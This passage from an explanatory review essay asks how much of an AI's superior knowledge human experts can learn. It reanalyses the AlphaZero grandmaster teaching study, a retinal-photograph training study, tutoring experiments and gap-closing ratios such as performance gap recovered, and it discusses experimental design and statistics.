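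Researchers can still compare dialogue with a fixed lesson by assigning people to one or the other at random and giving everyone the same test. School systems evaluate human tutors this way, although no two tutoring sessions are the same. The result would show whether dialogue works better on average, but not why. Kim and colleagues also suggest using language models as stand-ins for learners during development. This would be cheaper, but a lesson that works on a model may not work on a person, which is also a weakness of testing a concept on an earlier AlphaZero.

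### Explanations and feedback

An explanation from an AI can make people's decisions worse if they have no way to check it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026; first posted December 2025) reanalysed 74 studies in which people made decisions with an AI's help. They measured synergy, which is how much better the person and the AI did together than the better of the two did alone. An earlier analysis of the same studies had found that synergy was negative on average and that explanations did not help.

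Berger and colleagues looked at whether people found out the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any groups that did. The results below are in standard deviations.

| | Results | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The harm from explanations without feedback is fairly clear, but the gain from explanations with feedback is less certain because its interval includes zero. The difference between these two effects is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Feedback made little difference when people had no explanations. A likely reason for this pattern is that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and feedback lets people discover which explanations to trust.

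None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so something else about the studies might explain the difference. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis accounting for 12 other features of the studies, and the direction of the results did not change. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Synergy also doesn't measure how well people learn the task, because they can do better with an AI just by learning when to accept its advice. In the three studies with records of every trial, people who had useful signals about the AI's accuracy did learn to follow an AI that outperformed them. That skill would be useless without the AI, so a study of the knowledge gap has to test people alone, as Callaway and colleagues did.

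Feedback is also harder to provide where AI is furthest ahead. A chess player can lose after a good move or win after a bad one, so the result of a game is weak evidence of whether any single move was good. The only immediate feedback may be the AI's own evaluation, in which case the learner has no independent way to discover that the AI is wrong.

### Finding what a learner is missing

Teaching someone what they already know wastes time, and correcting a single mistake may leave its cause in place. Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, give the example of a cook who puts a raw egg in the microwave. Telling the cook to use a pot corrects that mistake, but explaining that pressure builds up inside a sealed shell also helps the cook avoid a similar mistake with a whole potato.

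SENSEI is a system that tries to identify what a person doesn't know from the way they do a task. The researchers write an expert's knowledge as separate blocks of code, each describing the available objects or what an action requires and causes. One network compares the learner's actions with the expert's and predicts which blocks the learner has wrong or lacks. A second network predicts what the learner believes instead. The system then turns the difference between the learner's predicted beliefs and the expert's knowledge into short advice.

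In three simulated tasks, SENSEI correctly identified and described 73% to 83% of the learners' gaps. It had trained only on learners with one gap each, but the tests included learners with two or three. Between 46% and 66% of its corrections were right. General-purpose language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, located at most about a third of the gaps and correctly described at most about 10%, though newer models might do much better.

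Hiranaka and colleagues then tested SENSEI on 20 people in another cooking game. They withheld two instructions from each person, such as how to open a locked door, so they knew what each person hadn't been told. SENSEI corrected 89.5% of these gaps, but only 55.5% of its corrections were both needed and right. People received an average of 1.90 helpful tips and 1.64 unhelpful ones per session, yet rated its helpfulness at 4.27 out of 5.

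On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between people's actions and the expert's rose from 0.736 on the first attempt to 0.844 on the second. Everyone received advice between attempts, so some of the increase may have come from practice. The missing knowledge was also easy to supply, because a sentence is enough to explain how a door opens.

Applying this to grandmasters would be much harder. SENSEI needs the expert's knowledge in readable blocks, and a concept vector is a list of thousands of numbers. SENSEI also treats the expert's way as correct, so it could count a good alternative as a gap. When a grandmaster misses AlphaZero's move, the idea may have been unfamiliar, it may have been familiar but seemed irrelevant, or the player may have miscalculated. A teacher could ask for the player's reasoning and candidate moves along with the answer, because a player who considered Qc1 and rejected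 it needs a different lesson from one who never thought of it.

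## Testing experts before and after teaching

To show that teaching worked, researchers need evidence that the experts improved and that the lesson caused the improvement. In the grandmaster study, all four players matched AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson. But all four received the same kind of lesson, so the study had no untaught group for comparison.

### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

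Schut and colleagues worked with four of the strongest players in the world, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. In the preprint, the researchers thank Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave by name, but the published scores are anonymous.

Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. The researchers wanted to try as many concepts as possible because they could not tell in advance which ones people could learn. But because only one player tried each concept, a failure could mean either that the concept was too hard or that that player happened to miss it.

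In phase 1, the players tried four puzzles for each concept without help. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's analysis, which showed its preferred line and its second and third choices. In phase 3, they tried four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to phase 1 or phase 3.

The players worked at home. Schut and colleagues asked them to spend two hours on each test and an hour on the lesson in between. For a player with three concepts, that allowed ten minutes for each test puzzle and five minutes for each puzzle in the lesson.

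| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The article reports that the fourth grandmaster gained 6 points, which is correct only if the final test had 16 puzzles. The article lists 15, which makes the gain 9 points. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

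### A concept learned and a concept missed

One player seems to have learned the concept behind the bishop move to g5. The puzzles for this concept require moves that improve one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, often by exploiting a small weakness. Before the lesson, the player solved none of the four puzzles. In one of them, the player pushed a pawn to g5, while AlphaZero chose a quiet queen move that stopped a black knight from advancing.

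After the lesson, the player solved two of the four new puzzles. In one, the player moved a bishop to b3 to tie a black rook to the defence of a pawn before starting play on the other side of the board. In the other, the player, playing Black, moved a bishop to c6, which discouraged White from advancing a pawn.

Two solved puzzles are weak evidence on their own. If the lesson did nothing and the player could solve exactly two of the eight puzzles, a random split would still put both in the final test 21% of the time.

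A player seems to have missed another concept, playing for space and active pieces while behind in material. In one puzzle before the lesson, the player chose AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance to g4, but overlooked a queen move that was part of the plan. In one of the new puzzles, the player rejected AlphaZero's move, a push of the a-pawn, because Black could reply with a rook move to c5, keeping the extra material. AlphaZero treated the rook as badly placed there and kept pushing the pawn.

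Schut and colleagues conclude that the player did not learn this concept and may have needed more examples. The player's comments suggest that the first correct answer reflected only part of the idea. Without those comments, the scores would look as if the player had known the idea and then lost it.

### What counted as correct

An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers checked AlphaZero's evaluations against the results of playing the positions out, and they dropped positions where the evaluation changed abruptly over the sequence of moves. But they kept puzzles in which AlphaZero's move was only slightly better than the alternatives, because removing these would have left mostly short tactical problems.

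A good answer could therefore count as wrong. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero moved a rook to d1, while the grandmaster suggested moving either the rook or the king to e1. The researchers acknowledge that this puzzle taught little because many other moves were also viable. Scoring each answer with the Human–AI Gap would have given nearly full credit to a move almost as good as AlphaZero's.

The players also wrote down their reasoning, and a right move with wrong reasoning counted as incorrect. This rule helps exclude lucky guesses, but someone has to judge the reasoning. A judge who knows that an answer came after the lesson may read it more generously, so the judge should not know whether it came before or after.

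The study may have missed some partial learning. In phase 3, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues call this "overthinking" and suggest that players had learned the concept but trusted their familiar strategies more. Researchers could test this explanation by recording whether each player considered AlphaZero's move, both before and after the lesson.

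A first move that matches AlphaZero's can also overstate what a player learned. In a puzzle from another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's knight move to f4 but missed the later knight retreat to g1, an unusual part of the same plan. Asking for the next few moves as well would show how much of the plan the player understood.

### Checking the statistics

The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls the gain statistically significant. The average is right, because the players solved 11 more puzzles across 13 concepts, but the standard error doesn't match the published counts if the concepts are the units of analysis.

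A standard error estimates how much the average would vary if researchers repeated the study with other concepts. It depends on how much the 13 changes differ from one another:

SE = s / √13

Here s is the standard deviation of the changes. The article does not list the individual changes, but eight were positive, three were zero, two were negative, and they add up to 11. The whole numbers that fit with the least spread are five gains of 2, three gains of 1, three zeros and two losses of 1. Their standard deviation is 1.14, so the smallest possible standard error for whole-number changes is 0.32. The main text gives no formula for the 0.12, so it is unclear how the researchers calculated it.

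If the standard error were 0.12, the average gain would be about seven standard errors above zero and very unlikely to be due to chance. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain is 2.7 standard errors, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles, and the p-value is about 0.02. The rise in scores is probably still real, but the evidence is much weaker than the article suggests.

A sign test uses only the direction of each change. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time:

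p = 2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.11

This is above the usual 5% threshold, but the test ignores the size of the gains, so it can easily miss a real effect.

Both calculations treat the 13 concepts as independent, although each player contributed three or four of them. A player who was tired during phase 1 could show gains on all of their concepts for that reason alone. Counting each player once leaves only four results. All four are gains, which would happen one time in 16 if gains and losses were equally likely. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed to draw statistical conclusions.

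### Why the scores might have risen anyway

Even a very small p-value would show only that scores rose, not why. Schut and colleagues list several possible influences on the scores, including differences in puzzle difficulty. Because they split the puzzles at random, the final test was as likely to be harder as easier. Uneven difficulty therefore adds variation to the score changes, which the standard error accounts for, but doesn't bias them toward improvement.

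Priming is a more serious problem because it would push scores in one direction. The researchers accept that the lesson may have encouraged players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general, without teaching them the specific concepts. They argue that top players are less susceptible because they already look for such moves when they analyse.

That argument is reasonable for ordinary analysis, but the researchers had selected positions in which AlphaZero's preferred move changed late in training. After seeing 12 solutions, a player could work out that the natural move was often wrong in this test. Rejecting the natural move more often might raise the player's score even if the player had learned none of the concepts.

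Practice could have a similar effect, since by phase 3 the players had already spent two hours on puzzles of this kind and had become used to the format. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then took the same final test would have addressed both practice and priming. The researchers used this kind of control when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not when they taught the grandmasters.

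### Teaching ophthalmologists to see what a network sees

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) studied the skill of telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Neural networks can often do this. Ophthalmologists do not learn to do it and have no need to, since the patient's sex is already in the medical record. The skill suited a teaching study because the researchers could mark answers against that record instead of an AI's opinion.

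Researchers trained an image network on about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes. To see what it had learned, they used maps of the areas that most influenced its decisions, and altered photographs that the network rated as more male or more female. The altered photographs suggested that male eyes had more prominent blood vessels and a more prominent optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

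Such images are open to interpretation, so the researchers used them only as a source of ideas. They wrote down 14 specific hypotheses and measured the feature described in each one in 100 new photographs. They then retested nine of the hypotheses on another 400 photographs and confirmed five. Male eyes had a darker area around the optic disc, a greater total length of blood vessels, more vessel branches and more branching points. Vessels also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina.

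The difference in the number of branches was 1.07 standard deviations in the first 100 photographs but only 0.27 in the retest on the next 400. Effects that stand out in a small sample often shrink when retested, because some of them stood out by luck. A lesson based on the first sample alone would have included four differences that the retest did not confirm.

Some of the five are still uncertain. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. That is defensible because the hypotheses predicted the direction. With two-sided tests and the same correction for multiple comparisons, only three of the five would pass.

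Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each trial showed one male and one female eye, and the participant had to pick the male one. Everyone completed 100 trials without feedback, had about 15 minutes of training, and then completed another 100 trials without feedback. The training included a short presentation on the features and 50 practice trials with feedback.

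| | Before | During practice | After | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% | 2.63 |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% | 2.28 |

Before training, neither group did significantly better than guessing. Afterwards, each got about 14 more answers right out of every 100. Scores were considerably higher during practice than afterwards, so a study that reported only practice scores would have overstated the learning.

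The ophthalmologists' experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with earlier research on telling the sex of day-old chicks, in which beginners matched professionals once someone had shown them which feature to look for. The hard part may be discovering the feature, as it was in Brinkmann and colleagues' laboratory game.

### How large is an effect of 2.63?

The effect size d is the average gain divided by the typical spread in people's scores:

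d = (65.9 − 51.6) / 5.4 ≈ 2.63

The 5.4 combines the spread in the ophthalmologists' scores before and after training. The effect size of 2.63 is well above 0.8, the usual threshold for a large effect. Even so, the ophthalmologists, who had started out guessing, still got about a third of the answers wrong after training.

The value is high mainly because the participants' scores were so similar. The non-experts gained almost exactly as many points as the ophthalmologists, but their d was lower because their scores varied more before training. d also depends on the length of the test. When people guess on 100 trials, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 points, which is close to the whole spread here. A test with 400 trials would halve the spread due to luck and could give a much higher d for the same amount of learning. The gain in percentage points is easier to interpret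 in a study of the knowledge gap.

### Did people catch up with the network?

The network's AUROC was 0.66 on photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on those from a Vancouver hospital. AUROC measures how often the network would pick the male eye from a pair, which was the participants' task, so the network should get about 66% or 73% of pairs right. The trained participants got 66% right, which matched the lower figure and was 7 percentage points below the higher one.

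Delavari and colleagues say this is consistent with people having learned everything the researchers had extracted from the network. It's also consistent with people and the network using partly different features but being right about equally often. Running the network on the same 100 pairs and comparing its errors with people's would help decide between these explanations.

The network was also weak for an AI. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a network trained with about 175,000 photographs. It had an AUROC of 0.93 and identified the patient's sex correctly 86.5% of the time, or 78.6% on photographs from another source. The participants had nearly caught up with the small network but would still be far behind the larger one. Retinal photographs evidently contain more information about sex than the five features do.

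Delavari and colleagues used only healthy eyes, so the features may also differ in patients with eye disease. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* found that networks could identify a patient's sex from images of eyes damaged by diabetes. These networks did at least as well as earlier ones trained on similarly small collections of images, which may mean the disease affects men's and women's eyes differently.

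Both groups in the teaching study received the training, so comparing them shows how much experience mattered, but not how they would have done without the lesson. Repeating the test alone would probably not have helped much, since people were guessing and received no feedback. But the 50 practice trials did include feedback, and some people may have worked out useful cues from them. A control group could do the same practice without the presentation, and comparing it with the trained groups would show what teaching the network's features added.

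### What a control group reveals

Scores can rise a lot for reasons unrelated to the teaching method being tested. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 college students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI tools such as ChatGPT while studying. Everyone took the tests without AI.

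Students who studied without AI went from 30.6% correct to 56.3%. Access to AI added another 7.2 points. A study with only the AI group would have found a rise of about 33 points, which might all have been credited to AI. The control group shows that about 26 of those points would have come anyway, from ordinary study and any difference in difficulty between the two tests. The same subtraction isn't possible for the grandmasters.

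The 7.2 points are the effect of being allowed to use AI, and only about 70% of the students who had access used it. Contractor and Reyes estimate that actually using it had an effect of 10.4 points. Comparing users with non-users would be less reliable, because students who choose to use AI may differ in other ways.

Despite random assignment, students with access to AI were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, for example by looking something up. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains 1.2 to 1.6 of the 7.2 points. When they excluded everyone who admitted breaking the rules, the effect fell from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. The same problem could affect studies in which experts work at home, since any grandmaster could consult a strong chess program in seconds.

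About a week later, the students took an unannounced test. Those who had studied without AI averaged 50.0%, and those who had studied with access to it scored 3.9 points higher (p = 0.068). This advantage was roughly half its original size, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that it had shrunk. No student broke the rules in this session, so cheating on the test cannot explain the remaining advantage.

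The students could not judge the benefit themselves. On a scale from 0 to 10, those without AI rated their knowledge at 1.56 before studying and 4.79 afterwards. Students with access to AI did better on the test but gave almost the same ratings. The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", but such praise is also poor evidence that they had learned them.

### StudentBench as a model

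*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring in a study of 2,383 people. The tutors taught ordinary human knowledge, the material for the GRE, an exam that many American graduate schools use for admissions. But much of the design would also suit a study of machine-only knowledge.

Former writers of the GRE and similar tests wrote new questions for two matched tests of 27 questions each. Some participants took one version before the lesson and the other afterwards, and the rest took them in the opposite order. If one version was slightly easier, it raised some people's gains and lowered others', so the effects roughly cancelled out. In the grandmaster study, no puzzle appeared in the first test for some players and the final test for others, so differences in difficulty could not cancel out this way.

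After the first test, everyone spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to spend an hour with an AI tutor (one of 13), a human tutor, or educational videos unrelated to the exam. All three groups therefore had the same review, the same delay before the second test, and similar fatigue. Tutors could see a student's mistakes on the first test but not the questions on the second.

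Participants with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched the videos (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21), or between one and two more correct answers out of 27. The analysis adjusted for scores on the first test, because a group that started lower by chance would have had more room to improve.

Students taught by AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than those taught by human tutors, with a 90% interval from −2.18 to 1.03. This interval falls within the equivalence margin of 4.09 points that Northcutt and colleagues had set, so they conclude that the two kinds of tutoring are equivalent for the whole exam. They also showed equivalence for the mathematics section alone, but not for the verbal section. The margin is generous, at two-thirds of the AI tutors' advantage over the videos, but the interval rules out a shortfall of more than about a third of that advantage.

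The study also had no later test and no group that spent the hour doing practice questions alone. Its control group watched unrelated videos, so the 6.15 points measure the effect of the whole hour of tutoring, including whatever students would have gained from practice without a tutor. Comparing the tutored students with a practice-only group would show how much the tutor added.

Excluding people after random assignment can also bias the comparison. Northcutt and colleagues removed incomplete sessions and those with signs of low effort. If bored participants gave up more often in the video group than in the tutor group, the remaining groups might no longer be comparable. Researchers should report exclusions separately for each group and check whether the result holds when they include everyone with a final score.

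### A stronger test for experts

A new grandmaster study could begin with two matched sets of puzzles for each concept. To match them, researchers could try the puzzles on strong players outside the study. Half the participants would take set A before the lesson and set B afterwards, and the other half would do the reverse.

The researchers would randomly assign players to study either AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on a particular concept or its solutions to the same number of unrelated puzzles. Both groups would learn that AlphaZero often plays surprising moves, and both would get the same practice. If the group that studied the concept improved more on puzzles involving it, general priming would be a poor explanation for the difference.

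The tests should also include ordinary positions in which the natural move is best. A player who has learned only to distrust natural moves would do worse on these, while one who understands the concept would know when it doesn't apply. Scorers should not know which group a player was in or which test the answers came from.

The number of players limits how small an effect the study can detect. If the concept lesson alone produced the full 22-point rise, from 25% to 47%, the study would need about 70 puzzle answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At 12 puzzles per player, that is six players per group. If players who studied unrelated solutions reached 36%, so that the concept accounted for only half the rise, each group would need about 310 answers, or 26 players. These figures are based on every answer being independent, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher.

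When experts are scarce, each player can act as their own control. The four grandmasters studied different concepts, so each could also have attempted puzzles, before and after the lesson, on concepts that only the others studied. If their scores had risen by 22 points on the concepts they studied and by 15 on the others, only 7 points would be due to learning those particular concepts. This design needs fewer people but more of each person's time, and it would underestimate the benefit if learning one concept helped with another.

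A later test should use new puzzles and come without warning, as in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, so that players do not prepare for it. Both groups need to take it, because the control group may also improve or forget in the meantime.

The test should end with a full task. A player solving a puzzle knows there is something to find, but in a real game, the player has to notice this without help and then carry out the plan. Researchers could have both groups play human opponents from the same starting positions, chosen so that the concept is useful. Callaway and colleagues' planning lessons helped less as tasks became less like the training, so the gain on puzzles may be much larger than the gain in games.

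For the ophthalmologists, a full task would mean judging one photograph at a time, as they do in a clinic. Choosing between a male and a female eye is easier because they can compare the two photographs. Under the standard statistical model of such choices, someone who gets 66% of pairs right would get only about 61% of single photographs right, even if they had forgotten nothing.

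## Calculating how much of the gap was learned

The ophthalmologists gained about 14 percentage points and the grandmasters about 22. Whether that is a lot depends on how far ahead the AI was. The learnable share divides what the lesson added by the size of the original gap:

learnable share = (after − before − change in the control group) / (AI − before)

"Before" and "after" are the learners' scores. Suppose experts score 40% before teaching and 60% afterwards, the control group improves by 5 points, and the AI scores 90%. The lesson accounts for 15 points of a 50-point gap, so the share is 30%.

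### A similar ratio for language models

AI researchers already use a ratio like this. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how well a weak language model can teach a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large model on those labels. To find out how well the large model could do, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers. They called their measure "performance gap recovered", which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

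PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small teacher's score, "weak-to-strong" is the score of the large model it taught, and "strong ceiling" is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. When a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to make confident predictions.

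These figures are not a benchmark for human learners. GPT-4 was more capable than its teacher, so the lesson only had to bring out knowledge it already had. The ceiling was also a score that the same model had reached, whereas nobody knows whether a person can reach an AI's score.

The ratio has other problems that would affect studies of people. It is negative when the taught model does worse than its weak teacher, as happened on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025). *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the ratio is invalid if the weak model already beats the ceiling. The ratio is also unstable when the gap is small. If experts score 80% and an AI scores 82%, one extra point closes half the gap. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in the ratio between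 weak teachers offered no meaningful insight, and reported plain accuracy in its main text. A study of human learners should report the scores alongside the ratio.

### The grandmasters' share

The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson (25%) and 24 of 51 afterwards (47%). AlphaZero's score is 100% by construction, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. With no control group to subtract, the calculation is

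(47.1 − 25.0) / (100 − 25.0) ≈ 29%

Treating each puzzle as independent, the standard error of the gain is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 52 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 51) ≈ 0.092

or 9.2 points. The 95% interval for the gain therefore runs from about 4 to 40 points, which is about 5% to 53% of the gap. This treats the 25% starting score as exact, although it is also an estimate. When the AI scores 100%, the share equals the fraction of earlier misses that disappeared, and an interval for that fraction runs from about 4% to 48%.

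The four players closed 42%, 38%, 22% and 15% of their gaps. The first player gained 17 points more than the second, but they closed similar shares of their gaps because the second had less left to learn.

Subtracting a control group's improvement could change the result a lot. If an untaught group of the same size had improved by 11 points, the share would fall to about 15%. The interval would widen to about −19% to 48%, because the control group's scores are uncertain too. The published results cannot rule out that the lesson taught the players nothing about these concepts.

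The 100% ceiling is also questionable. Some puzzles had alternatives nearly as good as AlphaZero's move, and others may have required more calculation than a person can do. If an expert with all of AlphaZero's knowledge would match it on only 80% of the puzzles, the grandmasters closed 22 points of a 55-point gap, or 40%. Researchers could estimate the ceiling better by giving the puzzles to another program of similar strength and to AlphaZero's network with its search switched off.

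### The ophthalmologists' share

In the retinal study, guessing would give a score of 50%. The ophthalmologists scored 51.6% before training, which was not significantly better than guessing, so it makes sense to count from 50% and treat the extra 1.6 points as luck. After training they scored 65.9%, or 15.9 points above chance.

How much of the gap the ophthalmologists closed depends on which network they are compared with. Delavari and colleagues list the AUROCs of other teams' networks alongside their own, including two trained on far more photographs. These AUROCs are on the same scale as the ophthalmologists' scores, but the last column uses log-odds, explained below.

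| Network | Training photographs | Pairs right | Share closed | Share in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, on public photographs | 3,306 | 65.8% | 101% | 101% |
| Their own, on Vancouver photographs | 3,306 | 72.8% | 70% | 67% |
| Another team's | 173,819 | 93% | 37% | 25% |
| A third team's | 1,779,020 | 97% | 34% | 19% |

After 15 minutes of training, the same people closed either all of the gap or about a third of it, depending on which network they were compared with. These comparisons are rough because the networks and the people judged different photographs, but they show why a learnable share means little unless we know which AI it refers to. The share falls as AI systems improve, even if people remember everything they learned.

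In this study, the AI's score was less certain than the ophthalmologists' average. The 95% interval for the network's 72.8% runs from 66.7% to 78.9%. That uncertainty alone could put the share of the gap that was learned between 55% and 95%, while the uncertainty in the ophthalmologists' average would only move it between about 63% and 77%. Testing the network on more photographs would have improved the estimate more than recruiting more ophthalmologists.

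### An average can hide who learned

The laboratory game that Brinkmann and colleagues designed had the untaught groups that both of these studies lacked. Among people in the first generation that could learn from others, those in groups that had started with machine players scored about 405 points more per round than those in all-human groups (95% interval 293 to 514). Because chance decided which people joined which groups, no earlier test is needed, and the untaught people's score can replace "before":

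learnable share = (taught − untaught) / (AI − untaught)

In a computer simulation of the game, the researchers set the average reward at 1,400 points for the short-sighted strategy people usually find and 2,200 for the best strategy. If untaught people scored about 1,400 in the real game and machines scored about 2,200, the learners closed about half the gap, with an interval from 37% to 64%.

Some people probably learned nearly all of the strategy and others almost nothing, rather than everyone learning half. In each generation, about 30% to 50% of the people in the groups that had started with machines described in writing the strategy of accepting early losses. A study should therefore also report how many people learned, because that affects how to teach them. If everyone has learned half of the strategy, longer lessons may help, but if half the people have learned nothing, they may need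 a different explanation.

### The answer depends on the scale

On the percentage scale, going from 50% to 51% counts as much as going from 98% to 99%. But the second change halves the number of errors. Log-odds take this into account:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the proportion of correct answers. Elo ratings also work this way, since every 400 points multiplies the odds in the expected-score formula by ten.

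The grandmasters went from 13 right and 39 wrong to 24 right and 27 wrong. Their log-odds rose from ln(13/39) = −1.10 to ln(24/27) = −0.12, a gain of 0.98. The share learned is this gain divided by the distance from −1.10 to AlphaZero's log-odds. But AlphaZero made no errors, so its odds are 1 divided by 0, which makes the gap infinite and the share undefined.

The table shows what the share would be if AlphaZero had scored slightly less.

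| AI's score | Share in percentage points | Share in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34% | 30% |
| 99% | 30% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 29% | 12% |
| 100% | 29% | undefined |

The share of the gap that people learned is almost the same on the percentage scale whether the AI scores 99% or 99.9%, but in log-odds it depends heavily on how rare the AI's errors are. A test of 50 puzzles is too small to measure that.

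Statisticians often correct a perfect score by adding half a success and half a failure, but this correction is meant for a system that might eventually make a mistake. AlphaZero can't make one on this test because its own moves are the answer key. The correction also makes the share of the gap learned depend on the number of puzzles. The share would be about 17% with 51 puzzles and 12% with 500, even with the same players and program. A better solution is to have an independent judge score everyone, including AlphaZero.

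Percentage points suit a test in which each extra correct answer is worth the same. Log-odds are better when it matters how rare errors are, as in a screening programme that already catches nearly every case. Researchers should choose a scale before seeing the results and check whether another scale would change the conclusion.

### What the 29% leaves out

The grandmasters closed about 29% of the gap on puzzles chosen to show 13 concepts. Those concepts had passed filters that removed more than 98% of the candidates. The 29% applies only to those concepts and puzzles, not to the overall difference in playing strength between the grandmasters and AlphaZero.

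Nobody has measured how much of AlphaZero's advantage comes from these concepts. If, for example, they account for 2% of the difference in playing strength, closing 29% of that part would close only about 0.6% of the whole gap. The true figure could be higher if the concepts also help in other positions, or lower if players fail to notice when to use them in a game.

To estimate the share learned across all of a program's concepts, researchers would need to randomly sample concepts, including some that failed the filters, and weight each one by how much it contributes to results. They would also need a list to sample from, but the search for concept vectors may have missed many concepts.

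The result also depends on who the learners are. Top grandmasters may be unusually quick to learn from a few examples, but they may also have more habits to overcome. The ophthalmologists and the beginners learned equally well, but they were learning a visual skill that neither group had at the start.

### One study gives at most a lower bound

If a well-controlled study finds that people learned 30% of the gap, people can learn at least about that much, allowing for sampling error. A better teacher or more time could raise the figure. The grandmasters' 29% is not yet a secure lower bound, because the study had no control group.

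A low share can also mean that the researchers didn't extract enough from the AI. The lesson for ophthalmologists covered only differences that people had noticed in the network's images and then confirmed. An earlier study by Yamashita and colleagues, cited by Delavari and colleagues, measured about 40 features of retinal photographs directly. A combination of the features that differed between the sexes identified a patient's sex correctly 77.9% of the time. Some of those differences may be false positives, because the study tested many features on the same photographs without correcting for the number of tests. Still, the result suggests that a lesson could include more than the ophthalmologists were taught.

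Researchers can separate the two problems by giving a simple computer model only the features in the lesson. If the model got 68% of pairs right, the ophthalmologists, at 66%, would have learned nearly everything the lesson contained, and the rest of the gap would be due to what the lesson left out. If the model got 90% right, the lesson would contain much more than the ophthalmologists had learned.

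If people fail to learn a concept in one study, that is weak evidence that it can't be learned. A grandmaster who understood a concept well enough to solve half of its puzzles would still miss all four puzzles in the final test one time in 16. Even if 30 people tried a lesson and none learned the concept, the 95% upper limit on the proportion who could learn it that way would be about 10%. If the true proportion were 10%, at least one of a few hundred learners would almost certainly succeed, and might then find a better way to explain the concept. A concept that a typical expert can't learn may therefore still be learnable by someone else.

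### Is there an upper limit?

Perhaps people could eventually learn nearly everything an AI knows. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this idea the Principle of Explanatory Optimism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The strong form says that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of certain intelligent systems, and the weak form says that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and offer no arguments for it.

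Alternatively, some of what an AI knows may consist of "alien concepts", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi define as concepts that affect what the machine does but that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. They distinguish these from machine concepts that are merely unfamiliar, which people could learn with effort or a good explanation. Move 37 was unfamiliar in 2016, but Go players came to understand it, so it wasn't alien in this sense.

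The optimistic view is based on an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and human understanding may be universal in a similar way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that people have limited memory, attention and processing speed, but under the strong principle people have as much time as they need, along with good explanations and memory aids.

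This makes the principle more plausible but less relevant to experts at work. A person with enough paper could carry out every calculation in AlphaZero's network by hand without understanding why it rates one move above another. An idea that takes a year to work through would not help a grandmaster during a game. The principle also applies only to systems in the same "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. Until someone does, defenders of the principle could dismiss any concept that people fail to learn by saying it belongs to a different class.

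### The case for alien concepts

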